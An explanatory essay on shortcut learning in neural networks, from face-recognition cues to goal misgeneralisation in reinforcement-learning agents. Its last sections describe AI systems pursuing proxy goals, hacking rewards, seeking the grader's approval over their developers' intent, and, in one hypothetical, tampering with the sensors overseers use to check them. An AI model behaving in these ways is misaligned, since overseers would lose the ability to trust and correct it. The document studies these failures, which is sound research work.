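In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues call a rule like this a shortcut. A shortcut works on new examples from the same source as the training examples but fails when conditions change. An overfitted rule fits the training examples but fails even on new ones from the same source, while the intended rule still works when conditions change. The glasses rule is a shortcut because it would still score 95% on new photographs of the two people, as long as their habits stayed the same.

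Geirhos and colleagues trained a small, fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their locations. Shape would also have worked on the training pictures, and so would the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The researchers point out that the training data did not distinguish the intended rule from the others.

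They also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. More data alone doesn't remove this kind of cue. In the glasses example, a million more photographs from the same source would have the same correlations and lead to the same weights.

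To find a shortcut, researchers have to test the network on pictures in which the suspected cue and the intended one disagree. For face recognition, they could put glasses on people who never wear them, or give two people the same hairstyle. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) addresses the same problem in networks that identify individual jaguars. Earlier work had found that networks trained to recognise species in photographs from automatic cameras memorised the background, which made them less accurate at new sites. The jaguar study extends this finding to recognising individuals, where the intended cue is the pattern on the animal's flank.

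Such a test requires researchers to have a particular cue in mind, and some cues are hard to guess. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that networks can use features of medical images that people can't see, and argues for methods that locate the cue within the image. *SpurLens* (2025) searches automatically for misleading cues in models that process both images and text. All the models it covers recognised objects less accurately when the cues that usually accompany them were absent, though the size of the drop varied widely between kinds of object.

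### Why simple cues often win

In the example, glasses had the larger weight because they were the more reliable cue in training. A network can also depend on a cue that is no more reliable than the intended one but is easier to learn. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each training picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either the digit or the photograph was enough to predict the label perfectly. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers. Larger networks and several changes to the training procedure did not correct this.

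Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain part of this preference mathematically. They studied the last step of classification, in which a network computes a weighted sum of its features. If some set of weights can separate the training examples perfectly, gradient descent on the softmax loss gradually approaches the direction of the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least one. Suppose that nose width has the values ±1 and glasses the values ±5, because glasses cause a larger change in the network's activity, and that both cues are always right in training. The weights then have to satisfy $w_1 + 5w_2 = 1$, and the solution with the smallest sum of squares is

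$$w_1 = \tfrac{1}{26}, \qquad w_2 = \tfrac{5}{26}$$

Glasses then contribute $5 \times 5/26$, or 96%, of the output, although the nose is just as reliable. A cue that varies more needs less weight to have the same effect, so this kind of training favours it.

A network can rely on a prominent cue even when another cue is more reliable. In one simulation by Holstege and colleagues, the intended feature almost perfectly separated two classes, while the misleading one was five times as large but agreed with the label only 90% of the time. The classifier still relied heavily on the misleading feature. It got the remaining 10% of training examples right by memorising them, using hundreds of features that contained only noise.

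More data can reduce the preference for simple cues. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as describing the labels in as few bits as possible, counting both the rule and the corrections to its mistakes. In the glasses example, a rule based on glasses alone needs about 0.29 bits of corrections per photograph, and a rule based on both cues needs 0.17. If describing how to measure a nose takes an extra 1,000 bits, adding the nose to the rule shortens the total description after about 8,700 photographs. Marty and colleagues found that the features networks learned changed with the amount of data as this theory predicts. In this example, the rule that uses both cues still gives more weight to glasses because they are the better predictor.

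A preference for simple or prominent cues is not always harmful. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a training method that learns different features at more similar rates. The networks had to recognise digits in pictures containing one extra pixel that predicted the label only during training. Ordinary gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the more prominent cue. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better because it learned the digit as well as the pixel.

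### Hair colour and gender

A standard test with real faces uses CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The network must decide whether the person in each photograph is blond. About 44% of the training photographs show women who aren't blond, 14% show blond women, 41% show men who aren't blond and 1% show blond men. About 2% of the men and 24% of the women are blond, so a network can reduce its loss by treating signs that someone is a man as evidence that they aren't blond.

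Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a 50-layer network on this task. It was right 95.3% of the time on average, but only 46.9% in the worst of the four groups, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The worst group was presumably the blond men. Errors on a group that makes up 1% of the photographs can lower the average by at most one percentage point, so the average barely reflects the problem.

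Hair colour is the intended cue in this task but can mislead a network in another. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports tests on a version of CelebA deliberately skewed to make hair colour a shortcut. The ordinary network's activity maps often centred on the hair. Adding a component from a language model during training spread the activity over more relevant parts of the picture and improved accuracy when the shortcut failed.

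A network trained for another task can use people's identity as a shortcut. *Representation Learning and Identity Adversarial Training for Facial Behavior Understanding* (2024) describes networks trained to detect facial muscle movements on a dataset of only 41 people. An ordinary network learned to recognise these people and reached its best score, 65.45%, after three passes through the data. Another network, trained with a penalty for encoding identity, took 15 passes to reach 66.66%.

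### Beards, hairstyles and the gap between women and men

Face-recognition systems tend to make more mistakes with women than with men. In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) tested whether hair could explain this. Most of their photographs came from MORPH, a collection of police photographs with plain backgrounds and controlled lighting. On average, the network rated two men as less similar if only one was bald or only one had facial hair. Such differences make men easier to tell apart. Women's hair also tends to cover more of the face, which hides information.

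To compare women and men with similar hair, the researchers removed all photographs of people who were bald or had facial hair. They then matched each photograph of a woman with the photograph of a man in which hair covered the most similar area, and kept only close matches. They measured the gap between the sexes with

$$d' = \frac{|\bar{s}_1 - \bar{s}_2|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)/2}}$$

where $\bar{s}_1$ and $\bar{s}_2$ are the average similarity scores for pairs of women and pairs of men, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations. A value of zero means that the averages are equal. These are the results for a network trained with the ArcFace loss:

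| Photographs | Pairs of different people, before | After matching hair | Pairs of the same person, before | After matching hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH, African-American | 0.509 | 0.129 | 0.283 | 0.003 |
| MORPH, Caucasian | 0.246 | 0.185 | 0.208 | 0.004 |
| Second collection, Caucasian | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.228 | 0.000 |

The gap shrank in every comparison, but some of the evidence is weak because the matching discarded so many photographs. Only 684 photographs of Caucasian men from MORPH remained, showing 522 different men, so there were few pairs of the same person to compare. The researchers also measured the gap in 1,000 random samples of the same size. For pairs of different African-American people, the average gap was 0.503 with a standard deviation of 0.019, so chance can't explain a drop to 0.129. For pairs of different Caucasian people in MORPH, it was 0.235 with a standard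 deviation of 0.030, so a drop to 0.185 is much less convincing. A second network, trained on equal numbers of women and men, showed a clearer drop for this group, from 0.287 to 0.113.

Related studies disagree about how much hair explains. Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, found that the accuracy gap between women and men remained after they removed photographs in which hair or a hat covered part of the forehead. Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, found that systems failed less often to match women with their own photographs once the visible area of the face was made equal. *Is Face Recognition Sexist?* (2020) attributes these failures mainly to hairstyles, but the greater similarity between different women to biology, because women's faces vary less in size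 and shape. The large drop for different African-American people suggests that facial hair and hairstyle explain more of that similarity than this account implies.

Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024), in *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced*, changed the training photographs instead. They selected 5,000 men for whom they had 12 clean-shaven photographs and 12 with facial hair, then trained networks on different mixtures of these, together with the same photographs of 5,000 women each time. They used the same $d'$ formula, but to compare pairs showing one man with pairs showing two, so here a higher number means better recognition. The results for Caucasian men were:

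| Training photographs of men | Both test photographs clean-shaven | One with facial hair | Both with facial hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean-shaven | 5.35 | 4.76 | 5.36 |
| Half of each | 5.34 | 5.00 | 5.65 |
| All with facial hair | 5.16 | 4.52 | 5.50 |

Balanced training improved recognition when facial hair changed between photographs, but these pairs remained the hardest to recognize. A network trained on 12 million photographs did better in every category than networks trained on smaller sets, but the differences between categories were larger. It scored 7.95 for Caucasian men with facial hair in only one photograph, and 11.01 for African-American men with facial hair in both.

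Every man in the balanced training set appeared equally often with and without facial hair, so a simple correlation between facial hair and identity in these photographs can't explain the remaining difficulty. A beard also covers the chin and part of the cheeks, which leaves less of the face to compare. Ozturk and colleagues improved recognition by filling the beard area of clean-shaven training photographs with random pixels, which sometimes worked better than balancing. Recognition also improved for some pairs in which both men were clean-shaven, perhaps because the network learned to depend more on the rest of the face.

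Engineers can also correct for facial hair without retraining the network. *Beard Segmentation and Recognition Bias* (2023) reports that similarity scores fall as two photographs differ more in the amount of facial hair, whether they show the same man or different men. With a single threshold, the false match rate in the worst category was nearly 10 times the rate in the best category for African-American men, and nearly 25 times for Caucasian men. Adjusting the threshold to the amount of facial hair reduced both ratios to below two.

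### When a cue counts as wrong

In the glasses example, the network uses a wrong cue, because the link between glasses and identity is an accident of the training photographs. A network can also fail when it uses the right cue but can't measure it accurately. If it relies only on nose width, and harsh shadows make its measurements random, its accuracy will fall from 90% to 50%, the same level the glasses network reached when people changed their habits. Similarly, the higher error rates that NIST found for masked faces don't show that the algorithms had learned a shortcut, since a mask hides parts of the face that any sensible system would use.

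Researchers can distinguish these two problems by changing one thing at a time. Adding or removing glasses in well-lit photographs will change the glasses network's answers but not the nose network's, and changing only the lighting will do the reverse. Training on photographs in which glasses are unrelated to identity would correct the glasses network, while the nose network needs training photographs with shadows, or a second cue to use when it can't measure the nose.

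A cue can also predict well in all conditions and still be unacceptable. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool that Amazon developed from past human decisions. The tool favoured men, and removing applicants' names didn't help because the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. The past decisions were themselves unfair, but testing such a tool on new decisions by the same people would not reveal this, because gender would predict those too.

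Face-recognition embeddings also encode gender, which helps tell people apart because it rules out about half of all strangers. Designers might still object if the system then confuses women with each other more often than it confuses men with each other. They might also object on privacy grounds if an embedding reveals a medical condition that shows on the face, even if the condition makes the person easier to recognise. Designers can't use accuracy tests to decide whether a system should use such cues. They have to decide that separately and then test for the cue directly, for example by trying to read it from the embedding and by comparing error rates between groups.

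### Retraining the last layer

If the intended feature is still in the network, as the nose was in the glasses example, engineers may not have to train the whole network again. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks in the usual way, removed the last layer, and trained a new one on a small set of examples in which every group was the same size. Everything below the last layer stayed fixed. In the glasses example, such a set would contain equal numbers of photographs of each person with and without glasses. Glasses would then have no correlation with either identity or nose width, and the two equations would reduce to

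$$w_1 = 0.8, \qquad w_2 = 0$$

The network would now be right 90% of the time whatever anyone was wearing, although nothing about its nose feature had changed.

The researchers tested this on CelebA and on Waterbirds, a set of artificial pictures in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land.

| Task | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
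|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair (CelebA) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Water or land bird (Waterbirds) | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |

Average accuracy fell by about four points on both tasks because the averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually works.

In another experiment, the training pictures showed every bird in front of its usual background. The network was right only 38.4% of the time in the worst group when birds appeared in front of the other background, but 94% of the time when the researchers replaced the background with plain grey, so it had evidently learned to recognise the birds too. However, these networks had already been trained on ImageNet, so they may have started with features for birds.

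Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit always predicted the label in training, the networks misclassified every picture in the worst group, in which the two halves disagreed. Yet if the other half was also fairly simple, such as another digit or an item of clothing, a new classifier trained on the network's features could still identify it with high accuracy. When the other half showed a car or truck, this was possible only if the digit failed to match the label in some of the training pictures (1% or 5% in these tests). A shortcut that never fails in training can thus prevent a network from learning a more complex feature well, but a few exceptions may be enough to let it do so.

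*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) makes a similar distinction between what a network represents and how its last layer uses it. Some of its tests keep the network fixed and measure how easily a new classifier on top can learn a shortcut. Others train the whole network and vary how reliable the cue is early in training.

The balanced examples are essential. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated earlier reports that retraining helped even on examples with the same imbalance as the original data. They varied the ratio of small to large groups from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and the retraining, and found significant gains only when the retraining examples were better balanced than the original ones. The same is true of the glasses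 example, where refitting the last layer to photographs with the original correlations would give weights of 0.32 and 0.67 again. Engineers therefore usually have to know which cue is misleading and label it in at least some examples.

Retraining may also fail if the network mixes the two cues. In the earlier example of nose width and eyebrows, later layers could separate the features because two units mixed them differently. If a network has only one unit, which computes $x_1 + x_2$, no choice of weight can remove the glasses and keep the nose. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found signs of this in a network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. Nearly half the benign training photographs, but none of the malignant ones, showed a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin. Some units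 responded only to the lesion and some mainly to the patch. Others responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise, and the retrained layer still used some of these.

Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8% but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.4%. The evidence for mixed units comes from maps of a few example pictures, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that such maps can be inaccurate. But Parde and colleagues found that units in face networks also mix information, so the same difficulty could arise there.

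None of these experiments retrained a network that identifies people. A face-recognition system discards its last layer after training and compares embeddings instead. The nearest equivalent to retraining that layer would be to weight the directions of the embedding differently when calculating distance, using pairs of photographs in which glasses and hairstyle are unrelated to identity.

### Remedies that change the features

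Whitening is meant to correct the network's preference for prominent cues when no one knows in advance which cue is misleading. It rescales and rotates the network's features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. A misleading feature then gains no advantage from being large. For the simulation by Holstege and colleagues, their theorem implies that the intended feature should affect the output about 46 times as much as the misleading one after whitening. If nose width and glasses matched in every photograph, however, they would form a single direction, and whitening could not separate them.

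On Waterbirds, whitening the features before fitting the last layer improved accuracy in the worst-performing group by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped on CelebA, but had no significant effect on a language task in which the misleading cue was the presence of words such as "never". Holstege and colleagues suggest that this cue may not be a simple feature, and that it may be necessary for interpreting the sentences. Whitening relies on the misleading features being the prominent ones. It could reduce accuracy in a face network where the misleading cue, glasses, was less prominent than the shape of the nose.

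If designers know which information they want to exclude, they can remove its direction from the embedding, as in the test for a nose detector in the first section. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for gender in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They used a sparse autoencoder to find a gender direction, then measured how much the mix of women and men in CelebA search results differed from the mix in the whole collection. Removing the direction reduced this imbalance from 0.114 to 0.035, but it also lowered the model's hair-colour recognition score for the worst-scoring group from 0.755 to 0.629, where 0.5 is chance. A gentler version kept the score at 0.752 but reduced the imbalance only to 0.079. The researchers also warn that reducing one bias can strengthen another, which their method doesn't address. A face network that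 could no longer use glasses might similarly come to rely more on hairstyle, unless its training photographs also broke the link between hairstyle and identity.

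## From learned features to learned goals

When the glasses network in the previous section fails, it only gives a wrong name. A system that acts could do more harm with a similar error, because it might keep working towards something that merely accompanied success in training. AI safety researchers call this a proxy, an aim that matches the intended one in training but can differ from it elsewhere. The nose example explains only part of how a system could acquire a proxy, because a face-recognition network doesn't choose actions.

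Most experiments on this question use reinforcement learning, in which a system called an agent takes actions in an environment and training makes actions more likely if they lead to more reward. The reward is a number that engineers calculate from what happens, and it guides training as identity labels do in face recognition.

### How training could select a proxy

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between what training selects a system for and what the system itself selects for. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so. According to the paper, image classifiers generally aren't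 optimizers either, because training optimizes them for low error but they don't perform any optimization themselves.

If a trained network does search in this way, two objectives are involved. The base objective, $O_{\text{base}}$, is the training objective. The mesa-objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$, is whatever the network uses to choose between its options. In the simplest case they are related by

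$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\pi$ is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Training scores weights only by the behaviour they produce. Two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training therefore get the same score, just as two face networks with the same embeddings have the same loss whether or not they detect noses.

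In proxy alignment, a network optimises for a proxy of the base objective and does well in training because the two are correlated there. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of two cleaning robots. One aims to sweep dusty floors as often as possible, which makes floors clean. The other aims to fill its vacuum cleaner with dust, and the easiest source of dust in training is the floor. Both do well until conditions change. The sweeping robot may then scatter the dust so that it can sweep again, and the vacuuming robot may empty a plant pot for its soil.

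The paper gives several reasons to expect models to learn proxies. Many objectives often do equally well in training. If every door in a set of training mazes is red, reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. A proxy can also save computation. A child that aimed only to spread its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child that avoids pain can act at once. And because there are more proxies than faithful copies of the base objective, some proxy will probably be simpler to represent than the base objective.

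Extra information in the environment doesn't always help. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the light, not the button. But an agent that aims for button presses behaves exactly like one that aims for light, so training rewards both equally.

These arguments are theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues offered no trained network as an example and acknowledged that no complete theory existed of when a proxy would arise. They also judged that machine-learning systems in 2019 did not produce dangerous optimizers.

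### The agent that ran past the coin

Three years later, researchers trained agents that showed a closely related failure. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation as a case in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that gets stuck or walks into obstacles has failed differently, because it has lost its abilities.

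Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The behaviour was consistent across ten training runs with different random starts.

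The agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so it had some effect on what they did.

Varying the training levels changed the result. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often in the test, and more randomisation helped further. It is surprising that so few levels were enough. Suppose an agent that always runs right touches a randomly placed coin by accident half of the time. Its average reward in training is

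$$0.98 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 5 = 9.9$$

compared with 10 for an agent that always gets the coin. The difference is only 1%, but the coin predicts the reward perfectly, so an agent always gains by relying on it more. In the glasses example, glasses had to be wrong in more than a tenth of the photographs before the network favoured the nose, because nose width was itself wrong in a tenth of them.

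The exceptions also have to separate the two goals clearly. In a maze game, the researchers trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, presumably because heading for the upper right usually worked.

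*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a training method for cases in which such situations are rare. Regret is the difference between the best reward available in a level and the reward the agent gets. In the example above, running right has an average regret of only 0.1, but a regret of 10 in any level where the agent misses the coin. Ordinary training reduces the average regret, while minimax training is designed to reduce the largest, so it concentrates on the levels where the proxy fails. This works only if such levels can occur in the training environment.

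### What the agents had learned

Running to the end of the level is compatible with several proxies, including "move right" and "go to the wall". Each agent had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level and hardly changed when the researchers added or removed the coin. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and passed through every time, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor's behaviour fits "move right" and the critic's estimates fit "go to the wall", so a single reward had produced two different proxies in the same agent.

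Another game comes closer to the idea of a learned sub-goal, because the agent kept pursuing a step towards the reward after that step had stopped being useful. The agent received a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth collecting. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed what it had already collected.

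To define goal misgeneralisation formally, the researchers compare two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. One is that the agent was pursuing some objective $R$, and the other is that it was following a fixed rule $d$ with no objective:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each objective or rule is beforehand. An agent misgeneralises if its reward is low in the new conditions but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is higher than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading to the goal's old location came from an agent with an objective. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. The researchers had written the rules that generated these paths, so this tests the definition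 rather than a trained network. They note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments get larger.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study, uses a broader definition that isn't limited to reinforcement learning. The system's behaviour in the new setting has to fit some goal other than the intended one, and the system has to be capable of the intended task there. It counts as capable if a little further training or a better prompt would get it to do the task well. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally.

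By this standard, the glasses network arguably qualifies. Once people change their habits, its answers track glasses, and retraining the last layer quickly restores its accuracy to 90%. Langosco and colleagues avoid this conclusion by limiting their definition to reinforcement learning, because they think it is hard to distinguish failures of ability from failures of goal in a classifier. "Goal misgeneralisation" can therefore cover anything from a shortcut to a system that plans, depending on the definition.

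Shah and colleagues describe some failures that nobody deliberately set up. One agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers paired it with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed the partner and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe its own reward. In another game, agents collected apples and used shields against monsters. An agent trained on games of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters were gone, unlike an agent trained on games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters.

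### Where the nose analogy holds and where it fails

The CoinRun and face-recognition cases are similar. In both, engineers specify a measure of success, and training keeps whatever improves it. The CoinRun reward has no term for walls or for moving right, just as a face network's loss has no term for noses. Several solutions score almost equally well, and which one training produces depends partly on what is easy to learn. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2026 paper on what can be inferred about an agent from its behaviour, calls it goal-environment ambiguity when two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere.

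The analogy between learned features and learned goals fails when it comes to action. If a photograph shows a face without a nose, a nose detector gives a low output, and the network does nothing to produce a nose. Having a goal means ranking outcomes as better or worse, but training doesn't favour high outputs from the detector, because a narrow nose can help identify a person just as much as a wide one.

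Agents also learn many features that never become goals. The key-collecting agent must detect walls somehow to get through a maze, but it doesn't seek them out as it does keys. Evidence that a face network detects noses would therefore show that training creates useful intermediate features, but not which of them, if any, an agent would come to pursue.

Behaviour that looks goal-directed may have a simpler explanation. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes a system made of a huge number of "if X, then Y" reflexes, which could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to do so. Grace guesses that current training produces something closer to this than to a system that maximises a goal. The CoinRun agent might simply have a strong tendency to press "right". The maze agent is a better candidate for having a goal, because it found its way to the same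 corner through mazes with different layouts. But Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate an internal search.

### Faces that keep their noses

Grace also uses the example of noses to argue that learned values may be close to human ones. She is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who argued that human value is fragile. For example, if someone listed everything people care about except boredom, a system following the list might create one perfect moment and repeat it forever.

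Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical human face. Yet networks trained to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might leave it out, just as a person writing down human values from memory might forget to include boredom. A system that learns from a large amount of data instead makes mostly small deviations in many places. If it learns values as well as generators learn faces, it may omit very little.

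Her evidence on faces is informal. It consists of eight unselected pictures from a website of generated faces, and her recollection that almost none of the site's faces were badly malformed, apart from one covered in green goo. She also makes an exception for a system that has some other goal and only pretends to share human values, because its actual values could be almost anything.

A generator learns to produce pictures that resemble real photographs, so its training penalises obvious differences such as a missing nose. A face-recognition network has no such penalty and could ignore noses if other features were enough. Likewise, whether a learned version of human values would omit boredom depends on whether its training penalises the omission.

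#### Typical faces and extreme ones

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that most of the gaps have been addressed elsewhere or disappear in a slightly different version of the argument. On faces, they object that a generator only has to produce more examples of what it has already seen. People will want advanced AI to do better than any example, which means searching for outcomes that score highly. The equivalent for faces is to search for the picture that a face-detection network scores highest, and the result is not a face.

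They agree that small errors are harmless if they are small everywhere. Let $U(s)$ be the true value of an outcome $s$ and $U'(s)$ the learned value, and suppose the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $s'$ is the best outcome according to $U'$ and $s^*$ is the best according to $U$, then

$$U(s') \ge U'(s') - \varepsilon \ge U'(s^*) - \varepsilon \ge U(s^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

so choosing by the learned values loses at most $2\varepsilon$. The danger comes from errors that are rare but large. Suppose a network judges a million pictures correctly except for one patch of noise, to which it gives the highest score of all. Someone who picks a picture at random will almost never encounter the mistake, but a search for the highest score will find it every time. Jenner and Treutlein's own example is a system that tampers with the sensors people use to check on it. A learned measure of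 value could be right in ordinary situations and still give a high score to this one.

Defenders of the face argument answer that nobody uses face models in this way. A generator turns random numbers into pictures, and setting those numbers to their most probable values produces an ordinary face. Defenders also doubt that an agent with good values would search for whatever triggers its own judgement most strongly. People who want friends don't look for the person who would most strongly activate whatever in their brain recognises friends. Critics respond that a system asked for a very good essay has to find the best one rather than the most probable one, so its measure of quality has to stay accurate at the extremes.

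Which side of this disagreement is right depends on how future systems will make decisions, and we can't learn that from face generators. A system that mostly imitates good examples would resemble the generator, and one that searches widely for high scores would resemble the search for the most face-like picture.

#### Understanding values and holding them

A system may also understand human values without acting on them. Critics of the face argument say they always expected advanced AI to know what people want, and that the difficulty is getting it to care. A generator that draws good noses shows that a network can learn what faces look like, but not that training can make this knowledge into an agent's goal.

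Defenders reply that the two problems are connected. Some earlier writers on AI risk treated it as very hard even to communicate a concept such as "good" through examples. If a system can learn complicated concepts from labelled data, engineers can at least use those concepts to decide what to reward. This would help only if the system understands human values well enough while engineers can still change its goals, and critics doubt that it will understand them in time.

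#### What people can judge

People can easily correct a face generator because anyone can see when a face has no nose. They are less reliable at judging how complicated plans will turn out. Some plans in the training data may look excellent to raters but turn out badly. A system trained on those ratings would learn what looks good to people, and more ratings of the same kind wouldn't correct it, just as more photographs with the same patterns wouldn't correct the glasses network.

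Grace gives a partial answer elsewhere in her essay. People also learn many of their values from examples and end up with somewhat different ones. If a trained system's errors are no larger than the differences between people, she argues, the result may be no worse than a future shaped by someone else's values. This argument works for ordinary disagreements about what matters, but it is less convincing for mistakes that all the raters share, because those would push the system in one direction.

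### Tests on agents with many possible goals

CoinRun compares one intended goal with a few proxies. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tests a much wider range. The study trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze. Twelve trained on a single goal, such as a red cross, and the other 96 trained on one goal and then a second, with 3 million steps per goal. Brown and Young then put every agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that never appeared in training. For each pair, they recorded which object the agent reached first in each of 100 mazes.

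Nothing in the training determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, so its choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and modelled the choice between objects A and B as

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If the scores differ by 1, the agent should choose the higher-scoring object about 73% of the time. The researchers fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents' choices were therefore largely consistent. That consistency doesn't require an internal goal, because an agent that heads for whatever looks most like its old target would also choose consistently.

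Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a single comparison, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. Both results can be right if the outcome depends on the particular shapes and colours, but they also show how hard it is to predict a proxy from one example.

Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, that feature became stronger, and the agent learned much less about the new shape than it would have otherwise. The same thing happened in the earlier calculation with eyebrows and noses. Agents trained on the same two goals in reverse order could end up with quite different preferences.

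### Language models and their graders

Language models can learn proxies as simple as the position of an answer. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was correct for every training question, but the model learned to choose by position, and it also did this on kinds of questions it hadn't been trained on. This closely resembles a classifier's shortcut, and it shows that correct rewards don't guarantee that a model learns the intended rule. The result is only weak evidence about long-term goals, since the model only had to choose a letter.

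A more worrying proxy is the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs about the grader and checked whether its behaviour changed, much as one would disturb a nose feature to see whether a face-recognition network uses it.

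Researchers took two copies of the same model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. The first set said that the grader rewards completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second set reversed the two preferences. The second set would make the model less honest if it followed its developers, and the first set would do so if it followed the grader. The researchers used documents instead of a prompt because the model might disbelieve a claim in a prompt or recognise a test.

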